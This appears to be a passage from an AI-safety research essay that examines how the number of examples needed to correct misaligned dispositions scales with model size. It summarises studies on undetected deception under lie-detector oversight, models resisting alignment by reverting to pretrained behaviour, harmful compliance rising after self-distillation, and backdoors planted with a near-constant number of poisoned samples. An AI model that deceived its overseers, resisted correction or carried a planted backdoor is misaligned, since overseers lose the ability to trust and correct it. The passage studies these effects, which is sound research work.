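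Other training effects change direction with model size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 models repeatedly on their own outputs. Compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by about 65 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the difference arises because the small models complied more often before training and had less room to get worse. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), larger models learned less harmful behavior than smaller ones in one training environment and more in two others.

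Tuning a method at only one model size can also distort the curve. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a method for limiting misalignment that worked at 120 billion parameters, was unreliable at 30 billion and had mixed effects at 550 billion. The researchers had optimized its settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model. A burden curve through those three sizes would partly reflect how far each model's size was from the one used for tuning.

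One way around reversals is to keep the training constant and measure the behavior that remains, which gives a number even when the training backfires. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) did this with a lie detector that flags responses for closer review during training. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. However, the detector raised far too many false alarms when the training data differed from the data it was trained on. The outcome is also still a rate, so it has all the fitting problems that rates have.

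### Does burden measure the disposition or the training?

Canale argues that an exponent is specific to a combination of behavior, correction method and test. The evidence supports this, but the combination should also include the model's earlier training. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a single safety example to restore the safety training that models had lost through fine-tuning on harmful examples. The burden was this low only because the models had been safe before, whereas Canale's base models needed far more examples.

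The burden also doesn't measure whether a correction lasts. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. A large model could therefore reach a target quickly but also lose the correction quickly. Measuring the burden again after unrelated training would show whether that happens.

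The number of examples is a reasonable unit for measuring the effort of correction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied the opposite task, planting a backdoor, and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. If corrections work similarly, measuring effort as a share of the training data would make it appear to shrink whenever the dataset grew.

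Burden depends on the method, but this matters little to a developer who is planning a budget and will use the same method on the larger model. Even then, training is only part of the budget. In Canale's pilot, testing took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion or more parameters, and the burden included neither testing nor the work of finding the failures.

Burden is much weaker as a measure of a disposition, because larger models may learn everything from fewer examples. To control for this, an analyst could also measure how many examples it takes at each model size to change a harmless habit, such as a preference for one of two synonyms, by the same amount in log-odds. If the examples needed fall as N^-0.5 for both the habit and the risky disposition, the curve describes how fast models learn. If the disposition's curve is flatter, the disposition becomes harder to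 remove relative to the habit as models grow. A similar difference under several correction methods would be good evidence that this comes from the disposition itself.
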